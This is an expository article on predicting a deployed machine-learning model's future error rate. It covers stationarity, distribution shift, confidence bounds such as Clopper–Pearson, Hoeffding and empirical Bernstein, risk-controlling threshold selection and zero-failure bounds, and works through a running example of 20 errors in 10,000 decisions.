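# Predicting a deployed model's future error rate from its past: the stationarity assumption and confidence bounds on risk

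## What it means for a model's error rate to be stationary

Many machine-learning models make decisions that can be checked only later, such as when an auditor finds a wrongly paid insurance claim or a patient whom a model rated as safe falls ill. A team that logs these outcomes can count the errors and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate, using a method whose result is at or above the true rate with a stated probability, usually 95%. To use this bound as a limit on future errors, the team must assume that the process producing cases and errors will stay the same, which is usually called stationarity.

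Suppose a model made 20 errors in 10,000 logged decisions last year, a rate of 0.2%. Routine cases made up 98% of its traffic, and it erred on 0.1% of them. Hard cases made up the other 2%, and it erred on 5.1% of those, so each group contributed about ten errors. A standard calculation turns the 20 errors into a 95% upper bound of about 0.29%, but it uses only last year's decisions. If next year brings more hard cases, or the same cases with different right answers, the error rate can exceed that bound even if the arithmetic is correct. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010 did worse on those from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

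### Loss, and three kinds of risk

A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that scores one decision. For a plain error, it is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. A graded loss, such as the share of relevant documents that a search missed, can fall in between. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that if the loss has no upper limit, we can't tell how far the average in the data is from the true average without further assumptions. A rare, enormous loss that hasn't yet appeared in the log could outweigh all the losses recorded so far.

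The risk of a model is its expected loss on a stated distribution of cases. With $f$ for the model, $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the loss,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y).$$

For plain errors, risk is the true error rate, and the logged 0.2% is only an estimate of it. A model's risk is defined only for a particular stream of cases. The example model's risk is 0.1% on routine cases and 5.1% on hard ones.

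Once the distribution may differ from one decision to the next, it is no longer clear which risk a bound refers to. Podkopaev and Ramdas work with the running risk, the average of the true risks at each moment from the start of the record until now:

$$R^{(t)}(f) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X_i), Y_i).$$

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) is about the current risk, which is the expected loss on the cases arriving at time $t$. But a team planning for next year wants the future risk, which is the true average loss over a stated coming period.

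The running, current and future risks can differ widely. Suppose the example model's error probability climbed steadily from 0.1% at the first logged decision to 0.3% at the last. The running risk is 0.2%, which makes 20 errors the expected count, and the current risk is 0.3%. If the climb continues at this pace, the future risk over the next 10,000 decisions is 0.4%, twice the running risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that remain correct for the running risk under such drift, provided that the losses are independent. No such bound limits the future risk, because the log is compatible with the climb stopping tomorrow or accelerating.

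### Independence, exchangeability and stationarity

Observations are independent if knowing the earlier ones does not change the probabilities for the next. They are identically distributed if each one, taken alone, has the same distribution. Most of machine learning assumes both properties, together abbreviated i.i.d. Exchangeability is weaker and requires only that every reordering of the observations be equally probable. Stationarity is weaker still. It requires only that the joint distribution of the sequence of cases and losses stay the same when shifted in time, so that any pattern across 100 consecutive decisions is as probable in June as in January. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, every exchangeable sequence is stationary, and every stationary sequence is identically distributed, but none of the converses holds.

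The steadily climbing error rate is not stationary, but the errors can still be independent. The probability of an error rises over time, whether or not the model's earlier decisions were wrong.

In the opposite case, errors cluster. Suppose the model errs with probability 20% after an error, perhaps because difficult cases come in batches, and with probability 0.16% after a correct decision. The long-run error rate is about 0.2%, and a process that has settled into this pattern is stationary. It is not exchangeable, because two errors in a row followed by a correct decision are about 125 times as probable as two errors with a correct decision between them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of dependence with daily temperature, since hot days tend to follow hot days even when the climate is not changing.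 The paper is about conformal prediction, which surrounds each prediction with a set meant to contain the right answer with a stated probability. It concludes that the standard form of the method stays approximately valid when dependence is weak and the process is stationary, and that changes in the distribution are the serious problem.

Audit data can be exchangeable without being independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists sampling without replacement from a finite set as a standard source of such data. Suppose an auditor pulls files in random order from a log of 10,000 that contains exactly 20 errors. All orders are equally probable, but finding an error in the first file lowers the chance of an error in the second from 20 in 10,000 to 19 in 9,999. The dependence is trivial in this example, but *Exchangeability and randomness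 for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) shows that the gap between exchangeable and i.i.d. data may be vast for finite sequences. Since every log is finite, a guarantee proved for i.i.d. data does not automatically hold for data that are only exchangeable.

Whether a process is stationary also depends on the unit of time. A model that receives more hard cases at weekends has an error rate that varies by the day, but its weekly totals may be stationary. A team with such a model should compare whole weeks.

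### What most bounds require

Few bounds on risk need the full i.i.d. assumption. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, assume only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the expected loss, given all earlier losses, is always the same number $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}(L_t \mid L_1, \ldots, L_{t-1}) = \mu \quad \text{for every } t.$$

They derive valid bounds for $\mu$ under this condition, which doesn't require anything else about the losses to stay fixed. For example, a graded loss could be 0.5 every time in March and either 0 or 1 with equal probability in April, since its mean is 0.5 in both months.

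When each loss is either 0 or 1, the condition forces the losses to be i.i.d., because each loss then equals 1 with probability $\mu$ whatever came before. The distribution of inputs can still change. If the example model errs on 0.1% of routine cases in English and 0.1% of those in Spanish, traffic can shift from one language to the other and every bound on the error rate still holds.

Errors can be stationary without meeting this condition. The clustered errors above are stationary, but the expected loss is either 0.16% or 20% depending on the last outcome, and a bound that treated the 10,000 decisions as independent would be too tight. To make a forecast, the team needs the condition to keep holding after the log ends, or at least needs the future risk to be no higher than $\mu$. If the model's accuracy improves, its errors are no longer stationary, but an upper bound on the risk still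 holds.

### Stationary, and still misleading

Suppose chance determines at deployment whether a model will work in an environment where it errs on 0.2% of cases or in one where it errs on 2%. Within each environment, errors are independent. The overall sequence of errors is stationary and even exchangeable; as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes, averaging two or more i.i.d. distributions usually gives variables that are exchangeable but dependent. If both environments are equally probable, the risk before deployment is 1.1%, but the error rate the team observes over a long log will be close to either 0.2% or 2%.

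Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, treat the general case. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic processes, whose long-run averages over time equal their expected values. Chance selects one component, and a single record carries information about only that one. In their extreme example, a process emits either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. They measure dependence by finding the later event whose probability changes most once the past is known, and averaging the size of that change over possible pasts. For two components with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, this comes to $2\pi(1-\pi)$ and does not shrink however far ahead the event lies. In the example it is one half.

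They argue that this is not a defect, because a forecaster needs to predict the future of the sequence actually under way, and averages over environments that never occurred are irrelevant to that. For the team with 20 errors in 10,000, this is reassuring as long as the environment stays the same, since the bound then applies to the rest of this deployment. It does not apply to a second deployment at another company, where the environment is a new random draw.

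A more awkward case is an environment that rarely switches, say between the 0.2% and 2% regimes with probability 1 in 100,000 at each decision. The process is now stationary and ergodic, and a long enough log would show the 1.1% average. But a log of 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no switch. A team that has seen only the good regime then has about a 9% chance that a switch will lift the risk over the next 10,000 decisions above 0.29%, in addition to the 5% that the bound allows for bad luck in sampling. Shalizi and Kontorovich point out that ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly, so any guarantee for a finite record also needs a limit on how long dependence lasts. In practice, the log needs to be long compared with the regimes it might contain, and the log itself is poor evidence of whether it is.

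### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any change over time in the distribution of cases or of their correct answers. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The distribution of correct answers to each input | Cartoons of cats and dogs replace photographs |
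| Label shift | How common each correct answer is | What the inputs with a given answer look like | A disease spreads, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The correct answer to the same input | Often the mix of inputs | A new rule forbids posts that were acceptable before |

The cartoon example comes from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the input causes the answer. A growing share of hard cases in the running example is a sub-population shift, a category listed in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), in which each group keeps its own distribution and only the groups' proportions change. Each extra percentage point of hard cases adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk.

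Concept shift is the most dangerous type of shift for a forecast because the inputs may look the same as before. If every right answer to a yes-or-no question flipped overnight, the example model's risk would rise from 0.2% to 99.8% with no visible change in its traffic. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any learning system, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

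Real changes rarely fit just one category in the table. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of medical diagnosis, where a flu season changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. The categories can also be hard to apply. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies the pandemic's shift towards sicker hospital patients as concept drift, though the shift is at least partly a change in the mix of inputs.

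Podkopaev and Ramdas's division of shifts into harmful and benign is more useful for forecasting error. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, a doubling of hard cases from 2% to 4% is benign for the example model because it raises the risk to 0.3%, the most the tolerance allows. Any larger increase is harmful. Some large shifts don't raise the risk at all. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes form well-separated clusters of equal spread. A model that draws its line midway between them errs on about 2.3% of each class, so its overall risk doesn't depend on their shares.

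In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death within two weeks at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. They did detect one when the number of BNP and D-dimer tests run at another hospital changed, and among patients with respiratory disease, the probability that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived fell by 0.12. The test upgrade sounds more alarming than the change in test numbers, which suggests that a description of a change reveals little about its effect on a model.

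### Where change comes from

Some nonstationarity comes from changes in the world. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that in the three weeks after the hospitals saw their first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients setting off a sepsis model's alerts rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. More alerts do not necessarily mean more errors, but the model was clearly scoring a different population. Stocker and colleagues distinguish abrupt changes like this from gradual drift and from seasonal patterns, which recur.

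The people around a model also change their habits. A sepsis model may learn that doctors order a lactate test when they are worried. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* considers a hypothetical policy that requires the test more often. An order would then no longer signal worry, and the model would get worse even though the patients are the same. New diagnosis codes had a similar effect from 2020 onwards, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*.

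Risk depends on both the model and the stream of cases it receives, so updating the model can change the risk even if the cases stay the same. Changing the decision threshold can do so too, as can a supplier replacing the model behind an interface without notice. The 20 errors are evidence about the model version and threshold that produced them.

A deployed model can also cause shift itself. If a correct sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the log may record the warning as a false alarm. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that an effective model should change the world it operates in, so shift can be a sign of success.

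Adversaries are the worst case for any forecast from past frequencies. A fraudster who learns which cases the model gets wrong will send more of them. The risk on his traffic is 5.1% if he can only tell hard cases from routine ones, and 100% if he finds a type of case on which the model always fails. We cannot use the log of ordinary traffic to bound how much he sends.

### What a 95% upper bound means

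Suppose the example model's errors are independent and have a constant probability. If many teams each logged 10,000 decisions from such a model and computed a bound by the same rule, at least 95% of them would get a number at or above the true risk. The 95% describes how often the rule gives a correct bound across many logs. Any single bound, such as 0.29%, is either above the true risk or below it, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, warns against saying that a computed interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. That statement would need a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different error rates were before anyone saw the log.

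The guide also stresses that the 95% confidence level holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. The remaining 5% covers chance in which cases were sampled. It does not account for a pandemic or a new model version, and a 99% level would not either. The bound applies only to the average across all traffic, so the error rate could be below 0.29% overall and still be 5.1% on hard cases.

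Even under stable conditions, next year's observed error rate can exceed an upper confidence bound on the underlying risk. According to the guide, when two equally precise studies measure the same quantity, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time, because both estimates are subject to chance. The same reasoning gives roughly an 88% chance that the second estimate falls below a one-sided 95% upper bound from the first. A team that logs another 10,000 decisions with an unchanged model on unchanged traffic should therefore expect the new observed error rate to exceed the old bound about one time in eight.

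## Computing an upper bound on risk when the error rate is constant

Once a team has counted its 20 errors, it can compute the upper bound of 0.29% with one line of code. It takes longer to define what counts as an error, choose which decisions the bound covers, label a sample, select a formula, and specify the future period the bound applies to. Stationarity matters in different ways across these steps, and some of the work doesn't require it.

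### Fixing the loss, the population and the confidence level

The team should define the loss before it sees the outcomes. Suppose reviewers go through the 20 errors and decide that four were too minor to count. The bound falls from 0.29% to 0.24%, but it can no longer be called a 95% bound, because nobody checked the 9,980 decisions marked correct for missed errors.

The population is the set of decisions that the bound describes. Its definition should specify the model version, the decision threshold and the source of the cases. In the running example the population is all traffic, so a bound for routine or hard cases has to be computed separately. Ten errors in 9,800 routine cases give a 95% upper bound of 0.17%, and ten in 200 hard cases give 8.3%. Both bounds are about 1.7 times the observed rate, compared with 1.45 times for the whole log, because a bound's relative precision depends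 mainly on the number of errors.

Extra confidence costs little. Raising the level from 95% to 99% moves the bound for all traffic from 0.29% to 0.33%.

None of these choices requires assuming stability if the population is last year's decisions. But a population defined as, for example, "all claims that version 3 decides" also includes next year's claims, and a bound computed from last year's log covers those only if the process is stationary.

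### Sampling and labelling

If the team has labelled all 10,000 decisions, it knows that the log's error rate was exactly 0.2% and doesn't need a bound. If an auditor instead labels a random 2,000 of them and finds four errors, the exact method described below gives an upper bound of 0.46% on the error rate of the whole log. This bound holds even if the model's accuracy collapsed halfway through the year, because the calculation relies only on the auditor's sample being random.

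The 0.29% instead comes from treating the fully labelled log as a sample from a process that could have produced other cases and other errors. No auditor drew that sample, so the sampling step depends on stationarity. The team has to assume that the errors were independent and equally probable throughout.

Labels often do not arrive at random. If the team learns of errors only through complaints, it counts only the errors that people noticed. When a separate check shows that reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the team can divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.29% to 0.36%. This correction applies to future cases only if reviewers stay as careful.

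The sample must also not have been used to choose the model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if a "test set" helped to choose between two models, it gives a biased estimate for the chosen one. The simplest correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of candidates. If the example model was the best of ten on this same log, the permitted failure probability for each candidate is 0.5% instead of 5%, and the bound rises to 0.35%.

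### The exact bound for plain errors

If $n$ decisions are independent and each is wrong with probability $R$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, written $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which takes its name from two statisticians, asks how large $R$ could be before a count as low as the observed one becomes too improbable. With $k$ observed errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it is

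$$U = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

In the example, $n$ is 10,000, $k$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the true risk were 0.2%, the team would see 20 or fewer errors 56% of the time. That probability falls to 19% at a risk of 0.25% and to 5% at about 0.29%, so $U$ is about 0.29%. The bound fails only when the true risk is above $U$, which happens only if the observed count is among the lowest counts, whose combined probability under the true risk is at most 5%.

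*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends always using this exact binomial result when the loss is either 0 or 1. A common shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, which gives a bound of 0.27%. It relies on the average loss having a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor approximation when errors are rare. In the paper's simulations, with a million repetitions per setting, the shortcut's bound fell below the true mean more often than its stated confidence level allows in some cases, especially when the true mean was small.

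The exact bound remains valid under some drift in the error rate, as long as it refers only to the past. If errors are independent but their probabilities vary, their total varies slightly less than a binomial count with the same mean. The method therefore still gives a valid 95% bound on the running risk for the steadily climbing error rate of the previous section, although the current risk at the end of the climb is already above 0.29%. The team assumes stationarity when it treats the error rate as a single constant.

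A record with no errors at all raises questions of its own, which the next section takes up.

### Hoeffding's bound

Graded losses don't follow a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent losses between 0 and 1, and its proof shows where each assumption enters. Write $\bar L$ for the average observed loss, and suppose for now that every decision has the same risk $R$. For any positive numbers $x$ and $s$,

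$$P(R - \bar L \ge x) \;\le\; e^{-snx}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,e^{s(R-L_i)} \;\le\; e^{-snx + ns^2/8}.$$

The left-hand inequality applies Markov's inequality, according to which a non-negative quantity exceeds $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$. Independence then allows the expectation of a product to become a product of expectations. The right-hand inequality uses a lemma of Hoeffding's that limits each factor to $e^{s^2/8}$, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. The choice $s = 4x$ makes the result smallest, at $e^{-2nx^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

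$$R \le \bar L + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the example the square root is 1.22 percentage points, so the bound is 1.42%, about seven times the observed rate. The margin would be the same for 5,000 errors as for 20, because the formula does not depend on how much the losses vary. To shrink the margin to 0.1 percentage points, the team would need about 1.5 million decisions.

The proof does not require equal risks. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* states the inequality for independent losses with different expectations, in which case $R$ is the average of those expectations, which is the running risk. As with the exact bound, the team needs to assume constant risk only to apply the bound on this average to any particular moment.

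### The empirical Bernstein bound

A loss between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation as large as 0.5, and Hoeffding's bound allows for that. When the error rate is 0.2%, the standard deviation of a loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise is only about 0.045, one-eleventh as large. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive a bound that uses the sample variance to take advantage of this.

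They start from Bennett's inequality, which uses the true variance of the losses. If the team somehow knew that variance, its bound in the example would be 0.32%. Since it doesn't, Maurer and Pontil prove that the true standard deviation is unlikely to be much larger than the one in the sample. They then split the failure probability equally between the two statements. With $V$ for the sample variance, the result is

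$$R \le \bar L + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

In the example $V$ is 0.002. The square root adds 0.12 percentage points to the observed 0.2% and the last term adds 0.09, for a total of 0.41%. Most of the last term comes from having to estimate the variance. That term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the square root does, so it matters less in larger samples.

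Maurer and Pontil prove their main inequality for losses that are independent but may have different distributions. Here too, the data support a bound on the average of past risks, and the stationarity assumption extends that bound to future risk.

### Choosing a bound

When each output is either right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the best choice because it is exact and the others are looser. When losses are graded, the best bound depends on how much the losses vary. Suppose a document search misses 30% of the relevant documents on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between searches, and the team has logged 10,000 searches.

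| Bound | Losses it accepts | 20 errors in 10,000 | Average loss of 30% over 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 or 1 only | 0.29% | Does not apply |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.32% | 31.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.41% | 30.2% |
| Hoeffding | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1.42% | 31.2% |

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound in the table, which Bates and colleagues use, takes the better of two results, a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and an inequality of Bentkus. Bentkus's inequality limits the chance of a low average loss to $e$ (about 2.7) times the corresponding binomial probability. The combined bound does well when the average loss is close to zero, because a nonnegative loss with a tiny average can't vary much. The empirical Bernstein bound does better in the search example, where the average is large and the spread is small.

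For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas over both of these. In their simulations it was tighter for every graded distribution they tried. To compute it, the team places a series of hypothetical bets against each candidate value of the risk and rules out the values against which the bets would have won a large sum. Hoeffding's bound is still useful for planning, since the team can calculate its margin before labelling anything.

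These calculations assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance. A team that recomputes the bound every week and stops once it is low enough needs the methods in the section on monitoring.

Bates and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the bound should be within 10% of the true risk. From their simulations, they conclude that this takes about 1,000 cases when the target risk is 10% and about 10,000 when it is 0.1%. The second figure is too low when each case is simply right or wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, 10,000 cases contain about ten errors, and the exact bound at their 90% confidence level is then about 0.15%, which is 50% above the true risk. For the example model, a 95% bound within 10% of the observed rate requires about 300 errors, or 150,000 decisions.

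### From an error rate to a number of errors

The final step is to state the period the result covers. People who budget for mistakes usually want a number of errors, such as how many to expect in the next 10,000 decisions. Multiplying 10,000 by 0.29% gives 29, but this ignores random variation in the coming year, which will put the count above 29 about one time in eight.

An exact calculation can include both. If the risk is the same in both years and each has 10,000 decisions, every error is equally likely to fall in either year. Suppose next year has 33 errors, for a total of 53. The chance that 20 or fewer of those 53 fell in the first year is the chance of getting at most 20 heads in 53 tosses of a fair coin, which is 4.9%. With 32 errors next year, that chance is 6.3%. The team therefore rules out 33 or more errors at the 5% level, and its 95% upper bound on next year's count is 32.

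The extra three errors arise because both years' counts vary by chance. A count of 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and next year's count has a similar one, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6.3. A more cautious team might take the worst plausible risk, 0.29%, and then the worst plausible count at that risk, 38. This bound is higher than necessary because it allows for an unusually low count in the first year and an unusually high count in the next.

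The upper bound on the error rate over a future period depends heavily on how many decisions the period includes. For the next 1,000 decisions, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of five errors, or 0.5%. For the next 100,000, it gives about 295 errors, or 0.3%, which is almost the same as the bound on the risk. A manager who requires a team to stay within 0.29% every month will see false alarms in months with few decisions.

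This step depends on stationarity more than any other in the procedure. An error is equally likely to fall in either year only if the risk is the same in both. If the risk doubles to 0.4%, the team should expect 40 errors, and the count will exceed the bound of 32 about nine times in ten. A sensible report therefore states the bound with its period and conditions: at most 32 errors in the next 10,000 decisions, with 95% confidence, for this model version and threshold and the same kind of traffic.

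### When errors come in clusters

Errors can be dependent even if nothing drifts. Suppose the 10,000 decisions came from 500 users with 20 decisions each, and the losses on any two decisions for the same user have a correlation of 0.1. A correlation of this size has a large effect when errors are rare. If the model makes an error for a user, each of that user's other 19 decisions has about a 10% chance of being wrong, fifty times the usual rate, so an error comes with about two others on average.

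The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would give the same precision. For $m$ decisions per user with correlation $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 3{,}450.$$

The 20 errors then carry about as much information as seven independent errors in 3,450 decisions. With those numbers, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound of about 0.38% instead of 0.29%. The bound on next year's count also rises, from 32 to just over 40, because next year's errors will arrive in clusters too.

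This adjustment is approximate. It gets the variance right, but the error count doesn't follow a binomial distribution, and a correlation estimated from 20 errors is very uncertain. A stricter method averages the loss for each user and treats the 500 averages as the sample. It assumes that users are independent but makes no assumption about the decisions within each user. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is then about 1.1%. The adjusted bound of 0.38% is much lower because it relies on the within-user correlation being only 0.1.

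The team can check the log for clustering. There is little sign of it if the 20 errors belong to 20 different users, but if they belong to three, the team has learned about only three users' problems and should not rely on 0.29%. The stationarity assumption must cover users as well as decisions, because the adjusted bound applies to next year only if new users resemble the old ones and their errors cluster to the same degree.

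When errors cluster in time and there are no users to group them by, the effective sample size depends on the correlations between losses over time. In the earlier example, the model errs 20% of the time after an error and 0.16% of the time otherwise, so the correlation between two losses falls by a factor of about five with each further decision that separates them. Adding up these correlations gives an effective sample size of about 6,700 and an upper bound on risk of about 0.32%.

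Mixing conditions turn this idea into guarantees by limiting how much the past can still affect the probabilities of events a given number of steps ahead, and requiring this influence to fade to zero as that number grows. A standard proof cuts the record into blocks and keeps every other one. With blocks of ten decisions, the example leaves 500 blocks, and the correlation across each gap is at most about one in ten million. The team can then treat the block averages as almost independent and add a small allowance for the remaining dependence. The resulting bound is usually loose. In the example, it is again about 1.1% if the retained blocks also have an average error rate of 0.2%.

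The team has to assume a rate at which dependence between errors fades, because a log may not contain any of the rare switches between regimes. Mixing also doesn't imply stationarity, since independent errors satisfy every mixing condition even when the error rate is rising.

### Using a bound to choose a threshold

So far the team has measured the risk of a fixed model. Often it can also adjust a threshold, and wants the most useful setting that keeps the risk below a limit. The team can use the bounds above to choose that setting before deployment, provided that the search does not invalidate the guarantee.

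Bates and colleagues do this for models that return a set of possible answers. A larger set is less likely to miss the right answer but is less helpful. They call their method risk-controlling prediction sets, and its goal is a risk of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They use labelled cases held out from training (calibration data) to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold. They then pick the threshold with the smallest sets among those where the bound is below $\alpha$ both there and at every more cautious threshold.

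Suppose the example model refers a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. A referral counts as returning all possible answers, so its loss is 0. The team wants errors on at most 0.1% of all incoming cases, with 95% confidence. In a calibration set of 10,000 cases, four errors give an upper bound of 0.092% and five give 0.105%. The team therefore raises the threshold until at most four of the original 20 errors remain.

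The team can look at many thresholds here without needing a correction. Raising the threshold can only lower the risk, so there is a threshold at which the true risk equals $\alpha$. If the team ends up with a threshold that is too permissive, it must have passed this one, and the bound there must have been below the true risk. That happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee depends only on the bound at this one threshold, even though the team doesn't know which threshold it is.

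The argument fails when a stricter threshold can raise the risk as well as lower it. For example, the error rate among the cases that the model keeps can move either way, because a stricter threshold removes correct decisions as well as errors. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such risks by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is above $\alpha$. For plain errors, the p-value is the binomial probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$, and a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

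The more thresholds a team tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each is tested at 0.5%, and one that keeps 9,800 cases passes with at most two errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually get better results with fixed-sequence testing, in which the team chooses an order beforehand, tests each threshold at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The same threshold can then pass with four errors. The order matters, though. At a limit of 0.1%, a threshold that keeps fewer than about 3,000 cases can't pass even with no errors, so a team that starts with a threshold that strict will stop at once.

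After either procedure, the team can use the same data to choose any threshold that passed, because with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them have risk below the limit.

Experiments support the mathematics. In one, Angelopoulos and colleagues set two limits for an image classifier, one on wrongly rejecting familiar images and one on missing the right answer. They allowed a 10% chance of breaking the limits, and the method broke them in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data. But splitting the data at random makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so such an experiment can confirm the calculation under that assumption but can't show whether next year's cases will satisfy it.

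Bates and colleagues require the calibration data and the cases in deployment to come from the same distribution, though the training data may come from a different one. Timans and colleagues object that users of both methods compute thresholds once and then deploy them indefinitely, although the guarantee assumes a static distribution. More calibration data makes this problem worse in one respect, because it leaves less room for the risk to rise. With 10,000 cases, the team in the example gets an estimated risk of 0.04%, which could more than double before reaching the limit of 0.1%. With a million cases, the bound is tight enough that the method allows a threshold with an estimated risk of about 0.095%, and a relative rise of 6% would exceed the limit.

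## Bounding the rate of failures that have never been observed

Suppose that none of the example model's 20 errors did serious harm, and the team wants an upper bound on the rate of seriously harmful errors. Dividing zero by 10,000 gives a rate of zero, which is no use for planning. The Clopper–Pearson method from the previous section still works, and with a count of zero it reduces to a short formula.

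### The zero-failure bound

If each decision independently leads to a severe error with probability $R$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ decisions is $(1-R)^n$. The upper bound is the largest $R$ that keeps this chance at or above $\delta$:

$$U = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence the logarithm is about 3, so the bound is about $3/n$, or 0.03% for 10,000 decisions. At 99% confidence the bound is about $4.6/n$.

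This guarantee is weak, because if the true rate were 0.03%, the team should expect three severe errors in the next 10,000 decisions. The coin-tossing argument of the previous section also gives a limit on the number of severe errors in the next year. If five severe errors occurred over two equal years, the probability that all of them fell in the second year would be 1/32, which is below 5%. With four errors, the probability would be 1/16. A year without a severe error is therefore compatible with as many as four in the next, even if nothing changes.

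The bound also shrinks slowly. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team needs three million decisions without a severe error. If one severe error occurs, the team needs 4.7 million decisions in total.

### Driving miles and flight hours

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher. Dividing 3 by the 2013 rate gives 275 million miles without a death. They found that test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances such demonstrations require, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

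A car that is twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, since it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

Aviation faced this problem decades earlier. Its rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of an aircraft type, which engineers take to mean a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The zero-failure bound then requires three billion failure-free flight hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recount an argument that Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, made in 1993. They argued that developers could not convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, and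 could not feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults would almost never cause a catastrophe. Software with a failure rate a thousand times higher than the requirement allows would still complete 10,000 hours of testing without a failure 99% of the time.

Regulators handle this differently. Western aviation authorities accept evidence that software developers followed good practice, and do not ask for statistical evidence about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for statistical testing, but usually for systems that are one of several layers of protection, so no single layer has to be so reliable.

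### Conservative Bayesian inference

If operation alone can't supply enough evidence, an assessor can add prior knowledge, such as how carefully the developers built and checked the system. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior distribution over possible failure rates. But the choice of prior can determine the answer. Under a uniform prior over rates between 0 and 1, a system that has made $n$ decisions without failure has about a 50% chance of making $n$ more without failure. Few assessors could defend that prior or any other fully specified distribution.

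In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two facts about the prior that the evidence supports. The method then searches all priors that fit those facts and reports the worst conclusion any of them allows.

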